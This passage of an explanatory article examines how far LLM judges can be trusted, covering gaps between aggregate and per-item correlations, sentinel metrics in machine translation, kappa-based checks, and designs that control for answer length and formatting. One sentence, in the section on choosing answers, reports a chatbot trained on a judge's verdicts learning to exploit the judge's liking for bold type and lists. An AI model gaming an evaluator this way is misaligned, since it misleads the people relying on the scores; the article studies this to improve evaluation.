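Liu correlated the length of answers with a judge's preference for them. Researchers find similar gaps between aggregate and per-instance correlations when they test a judge's reliability by correlating its scores with those of people or other judges. In these studies, each point in the aggregate correlation is a language model or a translation system rather than a strategy. The gap has several causes, and some of them have little to do with the judge.

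### Three judges and 32 models

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had 32 language models respond to 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and had three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) score every response from 1 to 10 on five criteria. They repeated this at 11 temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, for 105,600 evaluations in all.

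The judges ranked the models' average scores almost identically. At temperature 0, the Spearman correlation between two judges averaged 0.989. On single samples, the Pearson correlation averaged only 0.72. Song and colleagues computed the Pearson correlations separately for each model and temperature before averaging, so the 0.72 corresponds to a within-strategy correlation, not a pooled one.

Part of the gap arises because the figures are calculated differently. The 0.72 uses scores on single criteria and includes the higher temperatures. The published correlations for the 32 models have a mean of 0.78 when the five criteria are averaged first and only temperature 0 is included.

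The wide range of quality explains much of the rest. Eight of the models were base models, which have no training in following instructions and sometimes produce incoherent text. Average scores ran from 1.2 to 7.8, so even a crude judge could get most of the ranking right. The models in second to fifth place were only 0.2 points apart, but disagreements between neighbors barely lower a Spearman correlation across 32 models. If two judges disagreed about the order of first and second place, third and fourth, and so on, their correlation would still be 0.994. Averaging over 100 tasks also cancels much of the random disagreement, as it does for strategies.

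The judges agreed less about the better models, with a correlation of −0.51 between a model's quality and the judges' agreement about it. The judges' scores correlated at 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, which scored highest, and above 0.85 for five of the base models. Song and colleagues suspect that judges fall back on surface features when the answers are good. A simpler possibility is that a good model's scores vary less, so the same amount of disagreement lowers the correlation more. The weakest model fits this explanation. It averaged 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, which leaves little room for variation, and its correlation was only 0.60.

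*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between LLM judges and people. On 300 single responses, the correlation between their ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Agreement was substantially better across the 25 models' average ratings, though still poor for deference. The researchers attribute the improvement to averaging over prompts and raters.

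### What a shared rubric does to agreement

Song and colleagues also tested how much the judges' agreement depends on their instructions. In their procedure, a judge writes down background knowledge about the subject and the genre, lists its possible biases, writes a rubric with five criteria, and then scores the response. They varied how much of the rubric the judges shared, using responses from two of the models.

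| Rubric | Correlation for DeepSeek-R1 | Correlation for Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge writes its own | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Same five headings, own criteria | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude writes one for all judges | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| One fixed rubric, reused at every temperature | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Most of the increase came from giving the judges the same five headings: content, style, structure, language and creativity. Song and colleagues conclude that the rubric's structure accounts for 62% of the agreement. They get this figure by dividing the average increase, from 0.24 to 0.62, by 0.62, but correlations do not split into shares this way.

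It is also unclear whether the extra agreement is artificial. If one teacher grades an essay for its argument and another for its spelling, their grades will differ even if both grade well. A shared rubric makes them grade the same thing. The experiment does show that an agreement figure means little without the rubric, since the same judges and responses can produce 0.25 or 0.70.

### Whether surface cues produce the agreement

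Compared with the ordinary scoring checklist, the full procedure lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges had agreed because they all rewarded fluency, confident tone and tidy formatting, until the added knowledge led them to assess the content.

One example is a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China. With the ordinary checklist, Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. Neither accounted for China's 2021 ban on this kind of business. After the models wrote down their background knowledge, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

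The example is convincing, but it comes from the cases with the largest disagreements. In another case, a financial report with invented figures, all three judges used their knowledge to spot the fabrication and gave scores within 0.15 points of each other.

Separate rubrics could also explain the lower average agreement. Each judge writes its own rubric in this procedure, and the table suggests that this reduces agreement a lot. A longer procedure may also add random errors. Song and colleagues reject the random-error explanation because agreement rose by 0.22 on education tasks and 0.27 on academic ones, but fell by 0.06 on literature. However, each subject has only 12 to 19 tasks. With 15 tasks, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.85, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

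The figures by subject are also hard to reconcile with the overall result. The overall correlation fell by 0.18 at the same temperature, three times the drop in literature, which was the largest reported for any subject. This could happen if the judges had mainly agreed about which subjects deserved higher scores, or if the two calculations used different data.

Since the study has no human ratings, it cannot show which scores were more accurate. A more direct test is to change the surface of an answer without changing its content. Soumik did this with markdown, and four of the five judges clearly favored the markdown version. Those four would often agree on such pairs for reasons unrelated to content.

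Averaging does not remove a preference that all the judges share. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks at the level of a court judge, used four language models to score the answers. Their rankings had a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper suggests that the judges were responding to differences in quality. That may be right, but four judges that all reward long answers would also agree closely if some of the tested models write longer answers than others.

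### Scoring translations without reading them

Researchers in machine translation have known about the gap for longer. They use programs called metrics to score translations as a cheap substitute for human ratings, and they validate a metric by correlating its scores with those ratings. Wei notes that BLEU, an old metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, had correlations above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across segments, which are usually sentences or paragraphs.

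Correlations across systems depend heavily on which systems are included. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), leading metrics reached correlations of up to 0.9 over a large group of systems, but the correlation was sometimes negative among the four best. A few very bad systems can produce a high correlation by themselves, as the invented strategy did with its much longer answers.

Correlations over single translations avoid this problem, but they can be spurious too. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* with sentinel metrics, which are scorers that deliberately lack the information they need. They trained three to predict human ratings, one from only the source text, one from only the reference translation and one from only the translation being rated. The first two cannot measure a translation's quality because they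 never receive the translation.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) tested these scorers on English–German translations from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual competition. The table shows the Pearson correlations of the scorers and three ordinary metrics with human ratings.

| Scorer | All translations pooled | Average within segments |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET, a leading trained metric | 0.459 | 0.404 |
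| Sentinel with the translation only | 0.306 | 0.298 |
| Sentinel with the source only | 0.262 | 0 |
| Sentinel with the reference only | 0.246 | 0 |
| CometKiwi, a trained metric | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.196 |

With all translations pooled, the source-only sentinel beats BLEU and CometKiwi because some texts are harder to translate than others. Suppose people give two translations of an easy sentence 95 and 85 points, and two translations of a hard sentence 60 and 50. A scorer that gives 90 to any translation of the easy sentence and 55 to any translation of the hard one has a pooled correlation of 0.96 with the human ratings. But its scores don't show which translation of either sentence is better. They never vary within a segment, so the correlation there is undefined and counts as 0.

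Correlations within each system have the same weakness, since they also compare translations of different texts. On Chinese–English translations from 2023, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth with all translations pooled, third within systems and joint last within segments. A GPT-4-based metric with no special training on human ratings ranked seventh, ninth and joint first in the same three comparisons.

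The within-strategy correlation in a judged experiment therefore also needs careful interpretation, because responses to the same instruction still answer different tasks. Two judges' scores will correlate if both judges give low scores on hard tasks, even if they cannot agree on which of two responses to the same task is better. The 0.72 that Song and colleagues found needs the same care.

Trained metrics may also rely on such shortcuts. Perrella and colleagues found that one version of XCOMET correlated at 0.75 with the source-only sentinel but only 0.65 with human ratings. Some of this similarity is expected because the metric and the sentinel learned from largely the same data. But the metric also almost never scored a translation of more than 400 characters above 0.9, while people rated many of those translations as perfect or nearly so. Longer texts do contain more errors on average,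 so a metric can raise its pooled correlation by penalizing length, whether or not a particular translation has errors.

### Removing comparisons across texts

One solution is the group-by-item correlation, which is the average within segments in the table above. WMT traditionally used it before switching to pooled correlations in 2021, according to Deutsch and colleagues. Its drawback is that each segment usually has fewer than 30 translations. If all but one are perfect, the remaining one becomes an extreme outlier even if its error is trivial.

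DiIanni and Deutsch propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) instead. It has three steps:

1. Within each segment, take every pair of translations and subtract one human score from the other. Do the same with the metric's scores.
2. Include each difference in both directions, so that the order of the systems does not matter.
3. Put the differences from all segments together and compute a single Pearson correlation.

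The Pearson correlation of raw scores equals the Pearson correlation of all the pairwise differences between them, so the ordinary pooled correlation includes differences between translations of different texts. PDP relies on this equality but leaves those differences out.

The next table is an invented example with two translations per segment. People scored them by subtracting points for errors, so 0 is perfect.

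| | Human scores | Metric scores | Human difference | Metric difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Segment 2 | 0 and −20 | 0 and −15 | 20 | 15 |

The metric misorders a trivial difference in one segment, giving a correlation of −1, and correctly orders a serious difference in the other, giving a correlation of 1. The average is 0, but PDP is 0.99 because it gives larger differences more weight.

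When every task has the same number of responses, PDP gives the same result as subtracting each task's average from its scores and correlating what remains. The invented experiment, with three strategies and four tasks, meets this condition.

In the WMT data, PDP gives the source-only and reference-only sentinels a score of 0 and ranks the translation-only sentinel 16th out of 26, compared with 10th in the pooled ranking. DiIanni and Deutsch also entered two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. On English–German data from 2023, PDP ranked them first and second, while a measure based only on the order of translations ranked them fifth and eighth. However, a single extreme score can distort PDP.

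PDP removes only what all translations of a text share. Fluency can differ between two translations of the same sentence, and the translation-only sentinel still has a PDP of 0.22. Likewise, comparing responses within tasks in a judged experiment removes differences in task difficulty but leaves any differences in format between the strategies.

### Correlation without agreement

Two raters can also correlate well and still disagree about nearly every score. A judge that always gives 0.3 points less than people do correlates perfectly with them. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) therefore put 54 judges through two tests in *Judge's Verdict*. The judges compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, and three people scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

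The first test required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. The second used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two raters who agree on 80% of answers, when chance alone would produce 50%, have a kappa of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Han and colleagues compared each judge's average kappa with the three people to the people's average kappa with one another. A judge passed if it was at most one standard deviation below the human average, and 27 of the 36 did. GPT-4o passed the first test with a correlation of 0.818 but failed the second because its average kappa was 1.55 standard deviations below the human average.

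The principle is sound, but these judges do not illustrate it well. The nine that failed the second test have the lowest correlations of the 36, from 0.800 to 0.823, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same 27. The number of judges that pass also depends on the cut-off for kappa, and would be 18 with a limit of half a standard deviation and 33 with a limit of 1.96. The standard deviation is uncertain because it comes from only three pairs of people.

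Song and colleagues give a clearer example of judges scoring at different levels. Under their procedure, Gemini's scores averaged 9.0, Claude's 7.1 and GPT-5.1's 6.9. With the ordinary checklist, too, a measure that counts such differences as disagreement was 0.67, slightly below the correlation of 0.72.

### Right about pairs, wrong about rankings

A judge can agree poorly with people on single comparisons and still rank systems much as people do. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five judges on nine systems, with about 4,000 comparisons each. Their agreement with human votes on single comparisons was low, with a median kappa of 0.217. Yet two judges ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people. Two others ordered 6 pairs differently, and one ordered 15 differently.

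With so few systems, even these rankings are weak evidence. The researchers simulated judges that made as many errors as the real ones, but at random. All five real results fell within the range these simulated judges produced, so the rankings alone don't show whether the real judges' mistakes were random or came from a systematic preference.

The effect of an error on a ranking depends on which pair the judge gets wrong. Suppose that systems A, B, C and D are ordered from best to worst, and that two judges compare each of the six pairs once and each get four right. The first judge is wrong about A against B and C against D. It ranks the systems B, A, D, C, which has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the true order. The second judge is wrong about A against C and A against D. It ranks B and C tied for first and A and D tied for last, which has a correlation of 0.

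Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley–Terry model. If the strengths of two competitors differ by 0.1, the stronger one should win 52% of the time, so a wrong verdict is hardly surprising and matters little. If they differ by 3, the stronger one should win 95% of the time, so a wrong verdict is much stronger evidence of a problem with the judge.

They simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts exactly 60% of the time but made their errors on different pairs. The more a judge's errors fell on pairs far apart in quality, the worse its ranking was. The judges' rankings differed less in quality when they raised the overall agreement, because all the judges then ranked the items well.

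Brocai and Becker also had six small language models compare pairs of texts, judging 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. They measured how often each model chose the same text after the two swapped places, and how well its ranking matched human ratings. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in only 22% of pairs, and GPT-5.4-nano in 78%. Yet their rankings correlated with human ratings almost equally well, at 0.68 and 0.69.

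Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on all pairs had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of the ranking, which could be chance. The correlation was 0.90 for consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart, but only 0.25 for close pairs. Twelve points from six judges is a small sample, but the correlation for the pairs furthest apart was also high in each collection separately, at about 0.81 for the school texts and 0.99 for the essays.

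A similar mismatch appears when researchers rank chatbots. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested 12 judges on 18 systems. Ordering the judges by their accuracy on single comparisons gave substantially different results from ordering them by how well they ranked the systems. The orders differed even when both calculations used the same questions and systems, so aggregation itself made a difference.

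The best judges had rank correlations above 0.9 with a public leaderboard based on human votes. Agreement dropped sharply when Gao and colleagues counted only pairs of systems with similar ratings. On AlpacaEval's questions, GPT-4o's rank correlation fell by 0.25 for systems within about 40 rating points of each other. On the usual rating scale, a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. The researchers excluded pairs whose human ratings had overlapping margins of error, so the drop is not simply due to people being unable to tell the systems apart.

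The method of aggregation can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Llama-3.1-70B scored answers one at a time, ranking the systems by average score gave a correlation of 0.56 with the leaderboard. Converting the same scores into wins and losses on each question and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the correlation to 0.88. Gao and colleagues explain that some judges give most answers very similar scores. Small score differences between answers to the same question have little effect on the averages, but they still decide which answer wins.

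A stable ranking can also come from single verdicts that are hard to explain. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges score answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and give an overall verdict. In single comparisons, the criteria left 26% of the variance in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. After the verdicts were converted into one rating per model, the criteria explained almost all of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judges' uncertainty. Part of the near-perfect fit may also be due to chance, because a regression with five predictors can fit a small number of points well. With ten models, five criteria unrelated to the ratings would explain 56% of the variance on average.

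### Choosing a system and choosing an answer

When systems differ greatly in quality, a ranking based on averages is usually good enough, even if many single verdicts are wrong. Random errors mostly cancel over several hundred tasks, and the difference in quality outweighs most of the error that remains. The ranking can be unreliable if the judge favors something on which the systems differ, such as markdown, because averaging over more tasks doesn't remove that bias.

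Two versions of the same model are probably close in quality, so a judge's correlation of 0.95 over a wide range of systems is weak evidence that it can tell them apart. A developer who wants to compare the two versions would need to validate the judge on systems that are about as close in quality.

Averages are even less useful when a judge has to choose between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge picked the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 within prompts. Its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

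The higher correlation came largely from differences between prompts, as with the source-only sentinel. These differences don't help the judge choose an answer, because all four candidates respond to the same prompt. The judge's coarse scale also made choosing harder, because it gave equal scores in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21% to 61%.

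Training a chatbot on a judge's verdicts raises the same problem, because the chatbot learns from how the judge scores particular answers. Random errors may partly cancel over many examples, but the chatbot can learn to exploit a recurring preference, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where it began to use more bold and lists. Song and colleagues found that quality peaked after 400 steps of training on ordinary verdicts but held up until step 1,200 with verdicts from their knowledge-based procedure. They call this result preliminary because it comes from one small model and a subset of tasks.

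When a judge chooses between answers, Landesberg recommends reporting the correlation within prompts, the share of ties, and how much of the possible improvement the judge achieves. The last is the most direct because it measures what the user gains from the judge's choices.

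## Controlling for format in the design

A researcher can keep a judge's format preference from favoring any strategy by giving all the answers the same format or by varying format separately from strategy. Averaging over more tasks does not remove the preference. The two designs estimate the direct effect, which is the advantage a strategy has when formats are equal. She does not need either design to make a claim about the total effect, which includes any advantage a strategy gains through its format.

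### One layout and length for every strategy

The simplest remedy is to add the same format instruction to every strategy, such as "write plain paragraphs, about 200 words". If the outputs follow it, any remaining difference between strategies cannot come from layout or length.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) used this approach to compare summaries written by people and by language models. The researchers kept only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words, which left 286 articles in one collection and 276 in the other, and asked the models for 100-word summaries. This approach suits summaries because almost any article can be summarized in 100 words.

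However, models do not always produce answers of similar length. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, limited answers to 3,000 characters but set no minimum, and lengths still varied widely. For a comparison by human readers, it therefore used the three answers to each question that were closest in length. Selecting answers this way can make them less typical. If one strategy usually writes 400 words and another 150, the matched pairs will consist of unusually short answers from the first and unusually long answers from the second.

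Truncating answers to similar lengths is riskier. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests, as one option, cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. A 300-word answer compared with a 100-word answer would then lose its last 180 words, perhaps including its conclusion. Soumik's judges nearly always preferred complete answers to truncated ones, so this correction would probably favor strategies that produce short answers.

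Requiring the same format for every response can also weaken a strategy. A tight word limit may leave "Solve step by step" too little room for the steps, and a ban on lists handicaps an instruction that asks for a checklist. Running the experiment at several length limits, such as 100, 200 and 400 words, would show whether a strategy's advantage depends on how long the responses may be. If the strategy is itself a format, such as "answer in a table", holding format constant removes the difference being tested.

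### Removing format before judging

The researcher can also let each strategy write freely and standardize the format of the answers afterwards. Soumik recommends normalizing format before a judge compares different models. A short program can delete markdown symbols without changing a word, but the answers keep their length and structure, so a list without its bullets is still a series of short, parallel sentences. Tables and code may become hard to read, which would count against the strategies that use them.

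A language model can standardize more than a program can. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a model first answers the question without seeing the candidate answers. GPT-4.1 then rewrites both candidates in the style of that response, keeping their meaning and ignoring anything in it that bears on which candidate is right. This is fairly safe for a true-or-false question, the example in the researchers' prompt, because the content is a single word. In a long explanation, the rewriter might correct a mistake or drop a step.

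Researchers can also use normalization to test whether format caused a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions to maths problems that a judge had misgraded by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format with the same logic. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points and gave only 2 the correct grade. Untidy presentation therefore explains few of these errors, provided the rewrites preserved the logic. Some of the 8 improvements may be due to chance, because solutions selected for large grading errors tend to have smaller errors when graded again.

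### Crossing strategy with format

In a crossed design, the researcher produces answers for every combination of strategy and format. Two strategies and two formats give four kinds of answer, and the judge compares each kind with the same baseline on the same tasks. The table shows invented win rates.

| | Plain prose | Markdown | Effect of markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
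| Solve step by step | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Effect of "solve step by step" | +10 points | +20 points | |

The strategy effect averages 15 points and the format effect averages 25. If the researcher had let each strategy use its usual format, with direct answers in prose and step-by-step answers in markdown, she would have seen 40% against 80% and might have attributed the whole 40-point difference to reasoning.

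Markdown raises the win rate of the step-by-step answers by 10 points more than that of the direct ones. This difference is the interaction. Perhaps headings make a chain of steps easier to follow. When the interaction is large, the average effect of 15 points describes neither format well, so the researcher should report all four win rates.

Interactions measured in percentage points can be misleading because win rates cannot exceed 100%. A format that adds 1 to the log-odds of winning raises a 50% win rate to 73%, but raises a 73% win rate only to 88%. In the example, markdown adds 0.81 to the log-odds for direct answers and 1.39 for step-by-step answers, so the interaction appears on both scales.

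Interactions also take a lot of data to measure. With 200 comparisons for each of the four kinds of answer, the margin of error is about 7 points for the average strategy effect and 14 for the interaction, so the 10-point interaction could be due to chance. Halving that margin would take four times as many comparisons.

Researchers can test a judge in the same way. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes pairs in which the correct answer is much longer than the wrong one and pairs in which it is much shorter. A judge that always picks the longer answer would score perfectly if the correct answer were always longer, but it fails on the pairs in which the correct answer is shorter.

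A crossed design fails if the format instruction changes the content. For example, "answer directly, in 400 words" may produce padding, or the reasoning that a direct answer was meant to leave out. To avoid this, the researcher can generate one answer per strategy and then have a model rewrite it in each format.

### Changing only the format of an answer

Edits that change only the format, like Soumik's markdown and prose versions, can also show that a correlation is not causal. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of the same judge models score research proposals. For Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, observable features of the proposals predicted 46% of the variance in the gap between the two versions' scores. But shortening the proposals or removing their rhetoric did not change the gap.

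Changing only the format of an answer is difficult. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewritten answers to train reward models, calls ideal rewrites that change only one attribute intractable and uses approximations instead. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses answers to 142 questions that GPT-4 had rewritten with richer formatting, and warns that the rewrites may also rephrase or expand the text. A judge that prefers the rewrites could therefore be reacting to the emojis and headings or to a better explanation.

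Rewriting a text can damage its content even when the length stays about the same. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) studied how an AI agent continues a task from a shortened record of its earlier reasoning. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the record at 90% to 110% of its original length. The agent's success fell from 68 of 69 cases to 59, so the control could not isolate the effect of length. The researchers could detect the damage because the tasks had checkable answers, but a judge's preferences alone might not have revealed it.

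### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, cancels many of the rewriter's side effects by rewriting each answer twice. To test whether a reward model favors length, they start with a short answer and take three steps:

1. GPT-4o makes the answer longer, with instructions to change nothing else.
2. GPT-4o makes the longer version shorter again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researchers subtract the short version's score from the long version's.

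GPT-4o shortens each long answer and then lengthens it again. The average difference over all answers is the estimated effect of length.

The subtraction uses only the two rewrites because GPT-4o has not tidied the original. In one example from Reber and colleagues, an informal answer about computer drives scored 0.134 originally, 0.174 after GPT-4o lengthened it and 0.163 after GPT-4o shortened it again. Comparing the longer version with the original suggests that length adds 0.040, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.010. The remaining 0.030 comes from changes present in both rewrites, probably cleaner wording and layout. Across the eight randomly chosen examples they print for this test, the average effect is 0.019 when a rewrite is compared with the original and 0.002 when the two rewrites are compared. Eight examples are too few to measure length bias, but they illustrate how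 much rewriting itself can add to the estimate.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score in the same way regardless of length.

They also tested the method on a classifier that rates only how positive a film review is, so length should have no effect. They selected reviews so that length and positivity became increasingly correlated, until every long review was positive and every short one negative. A plain comparison of averages showed a growing effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate remained close to zero throughout.

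The method also casts doubt on how much OffsetBias improved on FsfairX. Plain averages suggest that retraining greatly reduced the preference for length. RATE suggests that the improvement was smaller and that the retraining may have led the model to penalize complexity.

The assumption about direction may not always hold. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the quality of ordinary rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites that added an attribute averaged 9.38, and those that removed one averaged 7.97. A more careful procedure narrowed the gap, with averages of 9.60 and 9.32. These ratings do not measure side effects directly, but if removal goes wrong more often than addition, the errors may not cancel.

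RATE also cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of information. Lengthening an answer adds information and shortening it removes some, so the differences in information do not cancel out the way tidier prose does.

Researchers also need to read some of the rewrites to catch errors. GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues told it not to. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since they paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

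### References of matching length

Hu and colleagues control for length by changing the reference answers and leaving the tested answers unchanged. AlpacaEval has one reference answer per instruction, and these average 364 words. Their version, AdapAlpaca, has five per instruction, which GPT-4 wrote to fit five length ranges from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference from the same range.

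To check the results, 25 people compared the same answers, with five assigned to each part of the data. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 under three instructions.

| Instruction | Original reference: judge | Original reference: people | Matched reference: judge | Matched reference: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
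| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Matching reduced the gap between the judge and people from 3–5 points to about 1. The gap also shrank in all six comparisons with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. But the human win rates changed a lot too, and concise answers did nearly three times as well against matched references. Matching therefore removes the preference for longer answers that people share with the judge, as well as any additional preference the judge has.

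Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to study Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the largest model, this training raised the average answer length from 184 to 267 words. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the original references and by 7.0 against the matched ones, so most of the gain remained.

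The match is only approximate, however. References in the 0–200 range average 146 words and those in the 200–400 range average 355, so an answer that grows from 190 to 210 words goes from usually being longer than its reference to usually being much shorter. Tülu 2's average length crossed 200 words during training, so the matched comparison may understate its improvement.

The references also differ in strength. Those in the shortest range win 21% of their comparisons with the original AlpacaEval references, while those of 600–800 words win 71%. A strategy that produces short answers is therefore compared with weaker references. Its win rate measures how good its answers are for their length, so two strategies with the same win rate may not be equally good. AdapAlpaca also does not control for lists, bold type or other formatting.

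### Comparing answers to the same task

Giving every strategy the same tasks also cancels out differences in how strictly judges score, provided the same judges score all the answers. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), for example, compares two teams of AI agents that each wrote a report on the same 43 laptops. A manager agent could send work back for revision in the hierarchical team but could only comment in the flat team. For each laptop, both teams had the same roles, tools and data, with the same language model in each worker role.

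Five judge models scored the reports from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4's scores averaged 3.86, while the other judges' averages ranged from 4.44 to 4.68. These differences are much larger than the flat team's average lead in usefulness, which was 0.09 points. But a score is roughly

score = judge's usual level + laptop's usual level + effect of the team + noise

Subtracting two scores from the same judge for the same laptop removes the judge's level and the laptop's level. If a strict judge gives the two reports 3.9 and 3.8 and a lenient judge gives them 4.7 and 4.6, both differences are 0.1.

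The judges agreed poorly on scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was at most 0.30 for usefulness and 0.17 for clarity. Yet all five judges rated the flat team's reports more useful on average, and four of the five rated them clearer. They often disagreed about particular laptops, and the correlation between two judges' score differences averaged only 0.29.

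Subtraction removes differences in how high judges score on average, but not in how widely they spread their scores. A judge that uses the whole scale produces larger differences than one that stays between 4 and 5, so it has more influence on the average. Subtraction also cannot remove a judge's preference for a feature that differs between the teams' reports. The reports were almost the same length (1,036 words for the flat team and 1,046 for the hierarchical one), but the hierarchical team used 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". All five judges may dislike hedging more than readers do.

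Two people compared the reports for 20 of the laptops. Excluding ties, they chose the flat team's report in 21 of 39 verdicts. One person chose it in 14 of 20 and the other in 7 of 19, so the human check is inconclusive.

### Checking that the control worked

A format instruction does not guarantee the intended format. Soumik asked a model to expand 50 answers, but 16 of the expansions were shorter than the originals. An earlier analysis used an answer's position instead of its measured length, which distorted the estimates of length bias.

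A table of measured format by strategy would reveal such a problem. In this invented example, the researcher asked for 150 to 250 words without lists:

| | Answer directly | Solve step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Average words | 196 | 208 |
| Answers within the word range | 97% | 81% |
| Average list items | 0.2 | 3.1 |

The average lengths are close, but almost a fifth of the step-by-step answers fell outside the length range and many still contain lists. The researcher should fix these problems before running the judge, or at least report them.

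If a model rewrote the answers, the researcher also has to test whether the content stayed the same. For tasks with a known solution, she can compare accuracy before and after the rewrite. For open questions, readers who do not know the purpose of the study can list claims that the rewrite added, dropped or changed. A program can check that all the numbers are still there.

A negative control is a test that should find nothing if the design worked. For example, the researcher can train a simple model to predict the judge's verdicts from differences in length, headings, lists and bold type, then test it on new tasks. Like the sentinel metrics in translation, this model has no access to the content. If the formats match, it should be right about half the time, or between 43% and 57% in most samples of 200 comparisons without ties. An accuracy of 65% would mean that format still differs and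 predicts which answer wins. This would not prove bias, since better answers may happen to have more headings, but the researcher could no longer claim to have held format equal.

Placebos are another useful control. Zhang and Yang tested whether two versions of a judge scored proposals differently because one had more knowledge, by giving both the same facts about each proposal. For the Qwen judges, this reduced the gap from 0.32 to 0.24 standard deviations. Irrelevant facts in a similar layout reduced it to 0.15, so the layout probably caused the reduction, not the information. In an experiment on strategies, the placebo could be an instruction such as "answer in five numbered points", which produces the layout of step-by-step reasoning without asking for any. If the placebo's answers win as often as those from "solve step by step", the researcher has little evidence that the reasoning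 affects the judge's choices.

Finally, people should compare a random sample of the same pairs, without knowing which strategy produced which answer. They should see the answers in random order, and the judge should see each pair in both orders. Soumik excluded one of three readers from the human comparison. That reader had chosen "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, which came to 14 votes for markdown and 16 for prose because the order was random. If the markdown version had always come first, the same choices would have looked like a unanimous preference for markdown.

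## Controlling for format in the analysis

A researcher who already has the answers and verdicts can still estimate what the win rates would have been if the answers had shared the same format. The usual methods add measured differences in format to the regression that predicts the verdicts. These methods take less work than randomized rewriting but require stronger assumptions.

### Style control

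The best-known version comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), the public leaderboard built on people's votes. LMSYS, the research group that started it, set out the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the fuller version of the article by Li and colleagues. The ordinary Bradley–Terry regression has one column per competitor, and style control adds one column per format feature:

log-odds that A beats B = *s*_A − *s*_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

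The *z* terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. The γ terms are the weights that voters seem to put on these differences. When every *z* is zero, only the strengths *s* remain, so they predict the winner at equal format.

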